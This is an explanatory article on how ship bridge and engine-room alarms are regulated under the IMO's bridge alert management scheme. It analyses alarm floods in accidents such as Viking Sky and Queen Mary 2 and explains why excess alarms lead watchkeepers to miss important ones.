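# Bridge alert management: how ship alarms are regulated and what alarm floods mean for human oversight of automation

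## What are bridge alerts, and why are there so many?

Bridge alert management (BAM) is a scheme for ranking, presenting and handling the alerts on a ship's bridge, the room from which the crew navigates. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for shipping, adopted it in 2010. An alert is any announcement of an abnormal condition, such as another ship on a collision course, a failed steering pump or smoke in the galley. The IMO sorts alerts into four priorities (emergency alarm, alarm, warning and caution), mostly by how soon someone has to act. Seafarers and most field studies use "alarm" for any alert that makes a sound.

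The IMO took up the subject because alarms had multiplied as ships added electronic equipment to their bridges. Baldauf, Benedict and colleagues reported in *Combination of Navigational and VDRbased Information to Enhance Alert Management* (2008) that signals from separate devices sometimes confused officers and distracted them from navigating. The seriousness of such a distraction depends on what the officer is supposed to be doing when the alarm sounds.

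### A watch on the bridge

At sea, the officer of the watch navigates the ship, typically for four hours before another officer takes over. A lookout usually stands the watch too, and a helmsman joins them when someone has to steer by hand. In difficult waters, the master (the captain) and a local pilot may also be on the bridge.

The STCW Code, the international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, makes the officer of the watch the master's representative, with primary responsibility for safe navigation at all times. Its text, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority reprinted in *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), requires the officer to check course, position and speed at frequent intervals, take compass bearings of approaching ships to see if they will pass clear, and test the autopilot by hand at least once a watch. The officer must also record the ship's movements and call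 the master if visibility drops, traffic becomes worrying, or an essential instrument or alarm breaks down.

Someone must keep a lookout through all of this. The lookout may have no other duty that would interfere, and a helmsman who is steering does not count as the lookout, except on some small ships. The officer may be the only lookout in daylight if it is clearly safe and help is at hand. There must be at least two people after dark, and the bridge may never be empty.

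Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, in the current edition of the IMO's *COLREG* (2026), still legally requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. Those other means include radar and electronic charts, which supplement sight and hearing but cannot replace them. The North of England P&I Association, a mutual insurer of shipowners, says in its guidance *Rule 5* (2016), "Looking means looking out of the windows, all the time."

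The old-fashioned wording has a practical purpose, because instruments miss things and are sometimes wrong. Baldauf and colleagues reconstructed a night-time collision from position reports the ships had broadcast by radio. One of the four ships involved was transmitting an obviously false heading, and the officers' behaviour gave no sign that any alarm had alerted them to the danger. A later paper from the same group, *Investigations into Enhanced Alert Management for Collision Avoidance* (2009), cites a Nautical Institute analysis of accident reports in which nearly half of all collisions happened because one ship had not recognised the other.

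The officer responsible for that look-out also has to answer the alerts, and most of them require a glance at a screen inside the room.

### The systems that raise alerts

Radar detects ships and coastlines by their echoes. Its plotting function, ARPA, tracks each echo and calculates how close the other ship will pass and how soon. An alarm sounds if both figures fall below limits that the officer can set, usually half a mile to one mile and 12 to 15 minutes. Ships also broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the collision calculation can use those reports too. ECDIS, the electronic chart, shows the ship's position and raises alerts about dangers on its route, such as shallow water. Satellite receivers supply position data to all of these systems and raise an alert when they lose their fix.

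Other alerts concern the ship itself. The autopilot has alerts for straying from the set heading or track. The steering gear (the motors and hydraulics that turn the rudder) has alarms for overload, electrical failure and low oil. Propulsion alarms warn that the engine is about to slow down or stop, or that the bridge has lost control of it. Fire detectors and sensors for water in the hull also report to the bridge, and the radio sounds when another ship sends a distress or urgency message. The bridge navigational watch alarm calls for help if the officer on watch stops responding.

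Many ships leave the engine room unattended for part of the day, so engine alarms have to sound somewhere else. *Sound the alarm!* (Lovro Maglić, 2020) describes a survey in which engine alerts sounded on the bridge of 90% of ships and cargo alerts on 56%. The navigating officer can often do little about these except acknowledge them (confirm having seen them) and check the information. The duty engineer or cargo officer is responsible for the repair.

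An integrated navigation system (INS) connects radar, charts, position receivers and other sensors, and compares their data. A single position receiver can report its own failure, but detecting a disagreement between two receivers requires a system that compares them. The IMO's definition of an INS in force in 2008 included timely warnings of both danger and a loss of integrity in the information. An INS therefore adds alerts to the bridge by design.

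### Who sets the requirements

Four kinds of body decide what a bridge must have. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts performance standards for each type of equipment. *Amendments to the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (IMO, 2018) traces this function to a resolution of the IMO Assembly. The standards are addressed to governments. For example, *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems* (2007) recommends that governments ensure that systems installed from 2011 onwards meet its terms.

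Each government, as a flag state, is responsible for the ships on its own register. The United States applies Rule 5 in its federal regulations, where eCFR's *Lookouts* describes look-out as a function for a member of the navigational watch. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and DNV, publish their own technical rules and survey ships against them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) turns the IMO's general wording into standards that laboratories can test against. Its INS standard, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2021), lists minimum requirements, test methods and required results.

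Nearly all of these requirements are minimums. The IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators* (2009), which collects alert requirements from many separate instruments, says that the number of alerts not required on the bridge "should be minimized", but it does not give a target number, provide a method, or say who is responsible. ABS concedes in *Alarm Management* (2025) that classification societies have traditionally prioritized compliance with minimum requirements, which may not encourage better alarm system design.

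### Alerts that can occur

Baldauf and colleagues found 48 mandatory alarms in the IMO's requirements for the main navigation devices. They then counted the alarm messages that manufacturers had built in. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a field study for Lloyd's Register, reports their results: 24 on a stand-alone AIS, 44 on a stand-alone ECDIS, 108 once a plotting radar was connected to the two, and 173 on a full INS. Because the 48 covers all the devices together, a fair comparison for a single device would use only the mandatory alarms that apply to it.

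| Equipment, as counted in 2008 | Mandatory alarms for the same devices | Alarms installed |
|---|---|---|
| AIS alone | 6 | 24 |
| ECDIS alone | 7 | 44 |
| Radar connected to AIS and ECDIS | 18 | 108 |
| Full integrated navigation system | up to 48 | 173 |

As standalone systems, AIS and ECDIS had a total of 68 alarms. Adding the radar and its connections brought another 40, but the counts do not separate the radar's own alarms from those the connections created. At least 125 of the full system's 173 alarms, more than 70%, were not based on any IMO requirement in that inventory.

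Maglić, of the University of Rijeka in Croatia, later counted 202 alerts on the university's bridge simulator, and puts the number that the IMO makes mandatory at 69. An engine simulator had another 482 alerts and a tanker cargo simulator 164. Adding the three simulator totals, he estimates that about 850 different alerts could sound on a bridge with full access to engine and cargo systems. All three were training simulators, and the total has not been checked by a count on a ship.

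The increases from 48 to 69 and from 173 to 202 don't necessarily show a decade of growth, because the 69 includes alerts from essential systems other than navigation, and the 202 is for one manufacturer's product.

 

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The figures do not support that, because the 69 includes alerts from essential systems other than navigation, and the 202 belongs to one manufacturer's product."]

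The counts do show alarms increasing with integration, and a wide gap between what the rules require and what manufacturers install.

### Alerts that do occur

Installed alerts vary widely in how often they sound, and some may never sound at all. Baldauf and colleagues recorded alarms on two ferries, three container ships and a cruise ship for their 2009 paper. On average, collision alarms (30%) and "lost target" alarms (20%) together made up half the total. A "lost target" alarm means that the system has lost track of a ship it was following.

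Settings contributed a good deal to the number of alerts. AIS triggered 72% of the collision warnings, and by default the equipment ran the collision calculation even for AIS ships that the officer had not selected. Crews seldom adjusted the distance and time limits to suit the waters. A limit that is sensible in the open sea will trigger warnings about many harmless ships in a harbour approach, which is one reason alerts tend to be most frequent when navigation is most difficult.

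In the Rijeka study, *The Impact of Bridge Alerts on Navigating Officers*, Maglić and Zec (2019) watched experienced officers handle alerts on a simulator. An alert took an average of four actions and 1.4 minutes to handle. Minor alerts usually took only a look and an acknowledgement. When a steering pump failed, almost all the officers acknowledged the alarm, switched off the autopilot, started the second pump, brought the ship back to its heading, reset the autopilot, and spoke to the master, the helmsman and the duty engineer.

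At the four alerts an hour that officers reported in a survey, handling alerts would take 22.4 minutes of a four-hour watch. This figure is rough because it multiplies a survey estimate by a simulator timing, and it leaves out the pauses in which officers thought about what to do next. Maglić thinks a tenth of the watch might be acceptable on average, but not if trivial alerts arrive while the officer is avoiding a collision. The officers considered 45% of alerts over-prioritised and distracting when they sounded.

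### Why alarms accumulate

People in the trade mostly attribute the surplus to the fact that adding an alarm gives the person who adds it some protection, while removing one is a risk. If a manufacturer leaves out an alarm and a pump fails, the owner may well ask why there was no warning. If the alarm was there but the officer missed it among twenty others, the officer has to explain instead. Schliemann-Haug says designers add alarms with little regard for the rest of the ship, for example to protect against warranty claims.

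Brian Sherwood Jones, a consultant, argued in the Nautical Institute's *International Maritime Human Element Bulletin* (2007) that regulators, lawyers and designers all like to add alarms "just in case", and that none of them has a duty to reduce false or distracting ones. He also argued that fear of liability discourages the use of software that holds back an alarm or lowers its priority.

Accidents also lead to more alarms, because the industry sometimes adds one when investigators find that a crew did not notice something in time. Safety reviews, which look for hazards before an accident, tend to result in extra alarms too. Each addition can be reasonable on its own. New technology keeps adding more, and Schliemann-Haug points to alarms for ammonia fuel and cyber security.

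This is testimony from practitioners, none of whom traces each of a ship's alarms to its origin. The 2008 counts fit their accounts reasonably well. The counts also suggest that manufacturers' choices matter more than IMO rules written after accidents, since mandatory alarms were a minority of those installed.

No one is in charge of the total number of alerts on a bridge. The IMO writes standards largely by type of equipment, and manufacturers design their own products. In the Nautical Institute's bulletin, Alastair Messer of Shell's shipping arm described gas-carrier yards that tended to treat automation as "black boxes" to bolt down, wire up and switch on. Schliemann-Haug found that the IMO, flag states and classification societies don't require a review of whether each alarm should exist, and that none of them sets a maximum alarm rate for one officer.

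In *Improving alert management system on the bridge* (2016), the classification society DNV GL (now DNV) proposed filling the gap with someone who would be involved from the start of each project to integrate the whole bridge and reduce the number of alerts. Under the motto "Argue alerts in, not out", each alert would have to be justified before it was included, whereas an alarm usually stays unless somebody is willing to take responsibility for removing it.

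## What part have alarms played in ship accidents?

Investigators have criticised alarms after several serious accidents, but they did not blame any of the six below on too many alarms alone. The best-documented alarm floods happened in the engine control rooms of two cruise ships, Viking Sky and Queen Mary 2, not on a bridge. The two navigation accidents involved too little audible warning. On Royal Majesty the only sound that announced a fault lasted about a second, and on Ovit the electronic chart gave no audible warning.

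Alarms may help to cause an accident, slow the recovery, or simply sound while other things go wrong, and accounts of alarm floods can easily confuse these roles. Engine-room alarm counts also include anything that registers in the alarm system, however trivial.

### Viking Sky loses power

On the afternoon of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power in a storm with 1,374 people on board while crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast with extensive shoals. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's final report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), attributes the loss of power to a shortage of lubricating oil.

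Four diesel generators powered the ship's propulsion motors, but one was out of service with a failed turbocharger. The oil tanks under the other three were 28% to 40% full, below the 68% to 75% the engine maker recommended, according to AIBN's *Interim report 12 November 2019* (2019). As the ship pitched and rolled, the suction pipes drew in air instead of oil. Oil pressure fell, and the protection systems shut down the engines.

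| Time on 23 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 0502–0904 | Four low-oil-level alarms sound on generator 4, and the engineers on watch acknowledge them |
| 1317 | The crew log the heavy-weather checklist as complete, including an item on oil levels |
| 1337 | Generator 4 has a low-oil-pressure alarm |
| 1340 | Generator 1 has a very-low-oil-level alarm, which clears within eight seconds |
| 1345 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down |
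| 1356 | Engineers restart generator 2 |
| 1358 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, the ship blacks out, and about 1,000 alarms register in ten seconds |
| 1400 | The captain broadcasts a Mayday |
| 1412 | Engineers start to pump oil into the tanks |
| 1422 | Generator 2 supplies the main switchboard again |
| 1427 | The ship drifts over a rock ten metres below the surface |
| 1437 | Both propulsion motors are working |

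The recovery took 39 minutes, by which time the ship was within its own length of running aground. Without propulsion, it would have grounded before the first helicopter or tug arrived.

### The oil alarms that morning

The last low-oil alarm sounded nearly five hours before the ship lost power. AIBN counted 18 low-level and low-volume alarms between 0500 and 0904, whereas the final report describes four low-level alarms, all on generator 4. The earlier count may be higher because it covered every working generator and included low-volume alarms. Each of the four alarms cleared within a minute, and the alarm system then removed it from the screen. Nobody added oil, and nobody mentioned the alarms at the change of watch.

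The number of alarms is only part of the explanation. Engineers had about 50 alarms in the watch from 0400 to 0800, or one every five minutes, and about 150 in the next watch. But 88 of those came in a two-minute burst at around 0845, probably because of a brief pressure fluctuation or a faulty signal at one sensor. Without that burst, the second watch had about one alarm every four minutes. That is three or four times the rate bridge officers reported in the Rijeka survey, but far below an alarm flood. NSIA still judged the total too high for one operator, given how the system presented the alarms.

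The engineers also had a more specific reason to disregard these alarms because they no longer believed the sensors. The equipment could measure depths of up to 15 metres, but the oil was only about half a metre deep, so small errors mattered a great deal. For generator 1, a mistake in the computer model of the tank took 568 litres off every reading. Crew and service technicians tried to correct the readings by changing the setting for the sensor's position, although the sensor never moved. This made the sensor agree with a manual measurement at one oil level, but they disagreed again as soon as the level changed.

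Over time the engineers lowered the alarm limits, probably to reduce the number of alarms. The limit for generator 4 was 3.0 cubic metres in 2017. On the morning of the accident the sensor showed 1.9 cubic metres with no alarm active, so someone must have lowered the limit further. Any engineer on board could change a limit, and the system did not record who had changed it or why.

However, the crew had a better measurement. During the morning watch they had measured the oil by hand, as they did every day, and found about three cubic metres in each of the three tanks. These figures were reasonably reliable and about half the amounts on the day the yard delivered the ship, although some of the difference was oil circulating in the running engines. The engineers logged the levels as normal because they had no minimum to compare them with. In 2016, engineers on a sister ship had asked the engine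 maker for the correct level and received no clear answer. The management company knew about the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident.

A better alarm display would not have supplied the missing minimum oil level. NSIA treats the alarm system as one of several influences on how the crew managed the oil, along with the missing instructions, the unreliable sensors and the cost of oil. It adds that these factors do not fully explain why the crew failed to top up the tanks before a forecast storm. The cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, killing all 33 people on board, had probably lost oil pressure in much the same way. Its owners had given the engineers no guidance about raising the oil level before heavy weather.

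### A thousand alarms in ten seconds

The blackout caused the thousand alarms, but they may have delayed the recovery because the alarm system gave the engineers very little help in sorting them. All alarms had the same priority, so an open refrigerator door ranked the same as an engine shutdown from low oil pressure. The system did not group related alarms, and it raised alarms for the generator that was already out of service. Even in normal operation, two or three full screens of acknowledged alarms were not unusual.

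The messages also appeared in an unhelpful order. When generators 4 and 2 stopped at 1345, the alarms showing the cause took about eight seconds to appear, and roughly 50 others registered in the meantime.

After the blackout the engineers concentrated on restarting the engines and did not begin adding oil for about 14 minutes. NSIA considers it "very likely" that the alarm interface reduced their ability to solve problems and make decisions. This is an expert judgement based on how overload generally affects people, since nobody could measure its effect on these engineers, and the investigators qualify it themselves. Red symbols on the control room's engine diagrams had marked the low oil pressure since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout. Video shows that after the blackout the engineers were mainly using diagrams of the engines and power supply, so they could have identified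 the low oil pressure without reading a thousand lines of alarms.

The other 25 minutes had more to do with procedure. Before the engineers could start an engine remotely, they had to reset its shutdown alarm at the engine and then in the control room. Some attempts failed because the engineers did these steps in the wrong order. They also had to match the speeds of engines whose load kept changing in the waves. The crew had practised blackouts, but never a full one with no standby generator, and NSIA concluded that insufficient training probably contributed to the delay. The control room had no sound recorder, which is one reason the first 14 minutes remain hard to explain.

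The ship's managers have since added a screen that shows only the alarms related to a blackout, and crews practise a full recovery at least twice a year. Both changes address weaknesses, but the accident does not show which would have saved more time.

### Engine rooms have no equivalent of BAM

Cargo ships and tankers originally monitored only their critical machinery, which kept the number of alarms manageable. A large cruise ship has thousands of sensors, including some for the temperature of the swimming pool. Yet when Viking Sky was built, no maritime standard gave specific criteria for designing an engine-room alarm system, and the IMO's Code on Alerts and Indicators gave only general guidance.

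NSIA found that no regulation equivalent to BAM covered engine-room alarms, and that many ships had poorly designed systems as a result. In safety recommendation 2024/18T, it asked the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the regulator of Norwegian ships, to propose that the IMO develop a performance standard for engine-room alarm management. The authority's director general welcomed the investigation in *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, but said that the authority did not endorse all of the recommendations. In recommendation 2024/17T, NSIA asked the ship's owner and managers to review the alarm system from the operator's point of view.

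Viking Sky is weak evidence about BAM because the rules did not apply in the room where the alarm flood occurred. The accident therefore cannot show that the rules failed, and it doesn't show that similar rules would have got the engines running sooner. Many alarms also sounded on the bridge when the power failed, but the bridge team realised at once that the engines had stopped and called the control room. Their navigation and communication equipment kept working throughout.

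### One alarm a minute on Queen Mary 2

At 0425 on 23 September 2010, an explosion in an electrical compartment disabled the liner Queen Mary 2 as it approached Barcelona. According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) report *Catastrophic failure of capacitor in aft harmonic filter room* (2011), all four propulsion motors shut down within seconds and a blackout followed. The explosion came from a deteriorated capacitor in a filter that absorbed electrical disturbances in the ship's high-voltage supply. The ship drifted in open water for nearly an hour, and no one was hurt.

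NSIA, which reviewed the case as a precedent for Viking Sky, reports that the duty engineer had acknowledged about one alarm a minute during the watch before the accident. At around 0349, about 36 minutes before the explosion, he acknowledged a series of alarms that indicated developing problems in the propulsion system, and took no action. One industrial standard defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the engineer had been acknowledging alarms at close to that rate for far longer than ten minutes.

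Of the six accidents, this one comes closest to the usual account of alarm overload, in which a person acknowledges so many unimportant alarms that they treat an important one the same way. MAIB recommended that the owner review the system and give priority to alarms that could affect the ship's safety. But the evidence covers only one engineer on one watch, and he might have overlooked the same alarms on a night with few others. An accident report also cannot show how many watches with the same alarm rate ended without incident.

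The accident also involved an alarm that never sounded. Cruise Industry News' *QM2 electrical failure leads to safety alert* (2011) reports that the only protection against a catastrophic failure of the capacitors was a detector for uneven current. Investigators found that the detector's transformer had failed. The detector had raised no alarm for years, and MAIB thought it had probably not worked for some time. With an alarm every minute in the control room, the crew could easily have assumed that the silent detector was working.

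According to MAIB's industry flyer *RMS Queen Mary 2*, the crew took until 0439 to confirm where the explosion had happened. The engineer missed the chance that the alarms gave him to investigate before the explosion, though the alarms did not cause it.

### Lost power on Stena Scandica, and flooding on Emma Mærsk

On 29 August 2022, a fire started on a vehicle deck of the ferry Stena Scandica as it crossed the Baltic from Sweden to Latvia with 241 passengers and 58 crew. *Marine accident report on fire on board Stena Scandica* (2023), by the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB), reconstructs the events almost minute by minute.

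The first alarm worked as intended. When it sounded at 1215, the two officers on the bridge went to the panel, identified the deck and sent a seaman to look. The crew raised the general alarm at 1218. The engineers then cut the power to the burning deck to protect the firefighters from electric shocks. They also cut the power to other services in the forward part of the ship that they thought unnecessary.

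At 1222 the bridge team noticed that the satellite receiver had stopped updating the ship's position. They switched to the second receiver, but it failed too, and then so did the AIS and one of the radars. Soon they suspected they had lost control of the rudder and the propellers, and at 1234 they sent two people to steer from the emergency position at the stern. They did not know why the equipment was failing. Meanwhile they were assembling passengers, talking to the rescue services and trying to work out how close the ship was to the nearest island.

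Shortly after 1311, the chief engineer noticed a lamp on the main switchboard showing that the backup batteries for the ship's 24-volt supply were discharging, which should happen only if the emergency switchboard had no power. Another lamp showed that the emergency generator was running. Both lamps were correct. An electrical officer went up from the engine control room on Deck 3 to the generator on Deck 8, and at about 1324 found that a circuit breaker had failed to close, so the running generator was not connected to anything.

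The chief engineer saw the lamp about 50 minutes after the first failure on the bridge. The emergency switchboard may have been without power for most of that time, but the instrument failures do not show exactly when it lost power, especially because the engineers had switched off some circuits themselves. The engineers could see whether the generator was running, but this did not show whether its power was reaching the switchboard.

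Nautilus Federation's *Skills prevail when systems fail* reports that DMAIB attributed the loss of control to "a cascading effect of major power supply failures". The fire had damaged cables between the emergency switchboard and the engine-room machinery. The crew restored propulsion about 90 minutes before the ship might have run aground. In this explanation, the fire and the vulnerable cabling caused the emergency, the slow diagnosis prolonged it, and an excess of alarms played no part.

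The flooding of the container ship Emma Mærsk also had a mechanical cause. On the evening of 1 February 2013, the ship had just started south through the Suez Canal in a convoy, carrying about 14,000 containers. According to DMAIB's *Emma Mærsk*, the leak began when a stern thruster, a propeller that pushes the stern sideways, broke down. Water filled the tunnel around the propeller shaft, and the wall between the tunnel and the main engine room then gave way. The shipping news site gCaptain adds that the wall's weak points were the openings where cables passed through it. Any alarms sounded after the thruster had failed, so they could have complicated the crew's response but could not have started the flooding.

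### Royal Majesty and the one-second alarm

The passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) estimated the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

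About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable of its satellite receiver came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method does not account for wind and current unless someone corrects for them. The autopilot steered by the estimated positions while wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship steadily off its track.

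The receiver signalled the change in several ways, which NTSB listed in a letter after the accident. It gave a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, that lasted less than a second in total. It displayed "DR" on its screen for as long as the fault lasted. It marked the position data it sent to other equipment as invalid. It also closed a switch to which an installer could have connected a louder alarm or a flashing light.

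The brief sound ended before anyone noticed it. The NTSB explained that the autopilot's software did not check for the "invalid" marking, so the central console, where the officers got most of their information, switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any visible change. The officers would have had to look at the receiver itself to learn of the switch.

A second alarm, the depth alarm, could have warned the crew later. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, nobody had reset it from zero to three metres when the ship left Bermuda. At three metres, it would have sounded as the ship crossed two other shoals before the grounding.

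The NTSB found that the probable cause was the officers' over-reliance on the bridge's automated features, together with deficiencies in training, in the design of the automation, and in international standards for designing, installing and testing integrated bridge systems. The article in Professional Mariner objects that this emphasis on automation left hardly any room for basic navigation practice. The disagreement affects the remedy, since a louder alarm would help officers who depend on the console, while routine checks against an independent source would catch errors that set off no alarm. On either reading, poor alarm design was part of the cause of this accident, but not of the one on Viking Sky.

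### Ovit and the chart that made no sound

The chemical tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, in the Dover Strait, early on 18 September 2013. Its planned route went directly over the bank, as MAIB's *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* (2014) points out. An inexperienced junior officer had drawn up the plan on the ECDIS without supervision, and the master had not checked it.

The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS unassisted grounding* (2015) reports that the ship passed close to the light float marking the bank at about 0417, began to slow down some 15 minutes later, and stopped aground two minutes after that. A cadet on the bridge had noticed flashing white lights ahead but had not identified them or told the officer of the watch.

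Two things were wrong with the chart's alarms. One was the safety contour, the depth line that an ECDIS uses to separate safe from unsafe water for a particular ship. It was still at the factory setting of 30 metres, although Ovit needed only 7.9 metres to float. That setting would class much navigable water as unsafe, so an alert based on it would have done little to distinguish the bank from water the ship could safely cross.

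The other fault was that the audible alarm was not working. Offshore Energy's *MAIB* quotes the investigators as calling it "disabled", while the Nautical Institute writes in a summary that it "did not work". A fault or an installation mistake would fit both descriptions, though "disabled" might suggest that someone had turned the alarm off, as crews sometimes do.

The Dover coastguard had a procedure for warning ships that approached the bank, but it did not warn Ovit because the officer on duty was unqualified, unsupervised and distracted. MAIB criticised the plan, the crew's use of the ECDIS and the coastguard as well as the alarm. A working alarm with a sensible depth limit might have prevented the grounding, but the planned route was already unsafe.

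The officer of the watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground. An engineering alarm sounded three minutes after the ship stopped, and he responded by setting both propulsion levers to zero.

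## Why do too many alarms make people miss the one that matters?

The engineer on Queen Mary 2 got an average of one alarm a minute, which left little time to deal with each. Lack of time is the most obvious reason for missing an important alarm, but there are three others. Other alarms can drown out the important one or push it off the screen. Alarms also interrupt the work that might have led an officer to notice the danger unaided. And people who have answered hundreds of pointless alarms come to expect the next one to be pointless too. These effects usually occur together, and investigators can seldom tell how much each contributed to an accident.

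### Too little time

An alarm is useful only if someone can still do something about the problem. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British workplace safety regulator (HSE), makes it a principle of alarm design that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse.

IEC 62682, an international standard on alarms in process plants such as refineries, divides the response to an alarm into stages. Schliemann-Haug applies the same reasoning to a ship's engine. The engine starts to overheat, its temperature passes the alarm limit, and the alarm sounds after a short delay. An engineer has to detect the alarm, diagnose the problem and open a valve for more cooling water. The water then takes time to reach the engine and cool it. If the engineer opens the valve too late, the engine shuts itself down before the water can cool it enough.

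A person therefore has less time to respond than the time between the alarm and the damage. Suppose a collision alarm sounds 12 minutes before two ships reach their closest point, and the officer's ship needs five minutes after a helm order to turn far enough to pass clear. The officer has seven minutes to notice the alarm, find the other ship, check the surrounding traffic and order the turn. On a ship that turns more slowly, the same alarm setting leaves less time.

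Alarm specialists told Schliemann-Haug that they typically want operators to have ten minutes to respond, and that alarms allowing less than five are rarely kept after a review. The American standard for nuclear plants is stricter. Designers must show that the operators' task takes no more than half the available time, and later trials with at least three different operators must show that it takes no more than 80%. Schliemann-Haug found that shipping's general code on alerts has no comparable requirement.

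All of this assumes that the operator starts on the alarm at once, which becomes less likely as alarms accumulate. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, has a simple formula for the workload:

W = R × T

The share of a person's time that alarms take up is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one needs. On a cruise ship's bridge in the Strait of Gibraltar, observers recorded a peak of 74 alarms an hour. If each took 40 seconds, they would need 74 × 40 = 2,960 seconds, which is about 49 minutes, or 82% of the hour.

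The 40 seconds is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Time per alarm | Share of the hour at 74 alarms |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds (a glance and a button) | 10% |
| 30 seconds (the example in EEMUA 191) | 62% |
| 40 seconds | 82% |
| 84 seconds (the average in the Rijeka simulator study) | 173% |

Above about 49 seconds per alarm, one officer could not keep up even with nothing else to do.

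An officer who spends 82% of the time handling alarms would not really be keeping up either, because alarms don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the officer takes them in order, each alarm waits an average of about 92 seconds at 74 alarms an hour, compared with three seconds at 12 an hour. These figures come from a standard queueing formula, T × W ÷ 2(1 − W), where T is the time each alarm takes to handle and W is the share of the officer's time spent on alarms. Alerts are ranked by priority so that the officer can tell which one is urgent and deal with it first.

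People under this pressure save time by not reading alarms. Schliemann-Haug asked 65 watchkeepers how often they had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them during a large fault or a demanding operation. Of the 34 engineers, 13 said always and five said mostly. Of the 31 bridge officers, six said always and six said mostly. In a British survey of control-room operators in the 1990s, 6% answered "always" and 21% "quite often". The gap between the two surveys is large, though they offered slightly different answer choices and covered different industries.

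### Alarms that hide other alarms

Schliemann-Haug reprints a letter about alarm noise from the captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships. The ship's chart alarms sounded from 12 displays, slightly out of sync. They exceeded 85 decibels on a bridge with a background level of 55 to 60, although the captain understood the rules to allow only ten decibels above background. During arrivals, an alarm for touching the edge of the planned route sounded every 10 or 15 seconds. The helmsman could not always hear the helm orders. An officer who cannot hear a colleague a few metres away may well miss a second alarm, especially one with a similar tone.

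Alarms can also hide one another on a screen. On Stena Scandica, the alarm system had registered the loss of power at the emergency switchboard long before the crew noticed it. Danish investigators, quoted by Schliemann-Haug, wrote that the signals were easy to overlook because so many other failures had flooded the system. Although the excess alarms did not cause the emergency, they helped prolong it, so the damaged cables explain only part of what happened.

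An alarm flood also makes it hard to notice a missing alarm. When protection systems correctly shut down machinery, each shutdown can raise its own alarm. Schliemann-Haug points out that engineers then have little chance of spotting the one machine that should have shut down but did not.

On some systems, an alarm that a watchkeeper silences but never acknowledges does not sound again when the same condition returns, so the watchkeeper can miss it. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes a cruise ship's departure during which observers noted 42 alarms while the system recorded 106. The other 64 either coincided with other alarms or stayed quiet because of earlier silencing, but the report does not give a figure for each cause. The watchkeeper may have noticed more or fewer alarms than the observers did.

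### Interrupted work

To check for a risk of collision, an officer takes two compass bearings of an approaching ship, some time apart, and compares them. If the bearing has hardly changed and the ship is closer, the two ships are probably on a collision course. An alarm between the two bearings may delay the second or make the officer forget the first. This can happen even if the alarm is genuine or the officer does not believe it.

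Schliemann-Haug found that engine rooms generally had more alarms than bridges, but that irrelevant alarms bothered bridge officers more. He attributes this to the nature of the work, since automatic controls adjust the flow of cooling water to an engine, while an officer manoeuvring a ship has to keep making corrections. One bridge officer told him, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe."

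Engineers have the same difficulty once something goes wrong. On one ship, they could acknowledge only one alarm at a time, so two engineers had to stop all other work to do it, mainly to silence the noise. According to the Danish investigators, the sound of countless alarms during the flooding of Emma Mærsk made it extremely difficult for the crew to concentrate.

Alarms can also interrupt rest. On ships that leave the engine room unattended at night, alarms wake the engineer on duty. Schliemann-Haug examined the alarm logs of five such ships for the hours between 10 pm and 6 am. At least one alarm sounded on between 83% and 94% of nights on three of the ships, and on 30% and 38% of nights on the other two. The logs do not record how tired the engineers were the next day.

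### Learned distrust

If a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm for it will be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose five of 10,000 encounters between ships are dangerous. A collision alarm sounds in 95% of the dangerous encounters, but also in 2% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Encounters with an alarm | 4.75 | 199.9 | 204.65 |

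Only 4.75 of about 205 alarms (2.3%) are real, so an officer would hear roughly 42 false alarms for every real one. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right almost 98% of the time but would ignore nearly every dangerous encounter.

A more sensitive alarm that caught all five dangerous encounters would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.4%. Halving the false alarms instead, to 1% of safe encounters, would raise it to 4.5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could sound in only about one in 2,100 safe encounters. Designers can usually get closer to that rate by narrowing the alarm limits, but the alarm will then sound later or miss some dangerous encounters.

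These figures are invented, and officers rate their real alarms as more useful. When Schliemann-Haug asked bridge officers about their ten most typical alarms, they said that about a quarter required action and that they read about a third and quickly forgot them. However, the question was about kinds of alarm, and a useless kind may sound far more often than a useful one.

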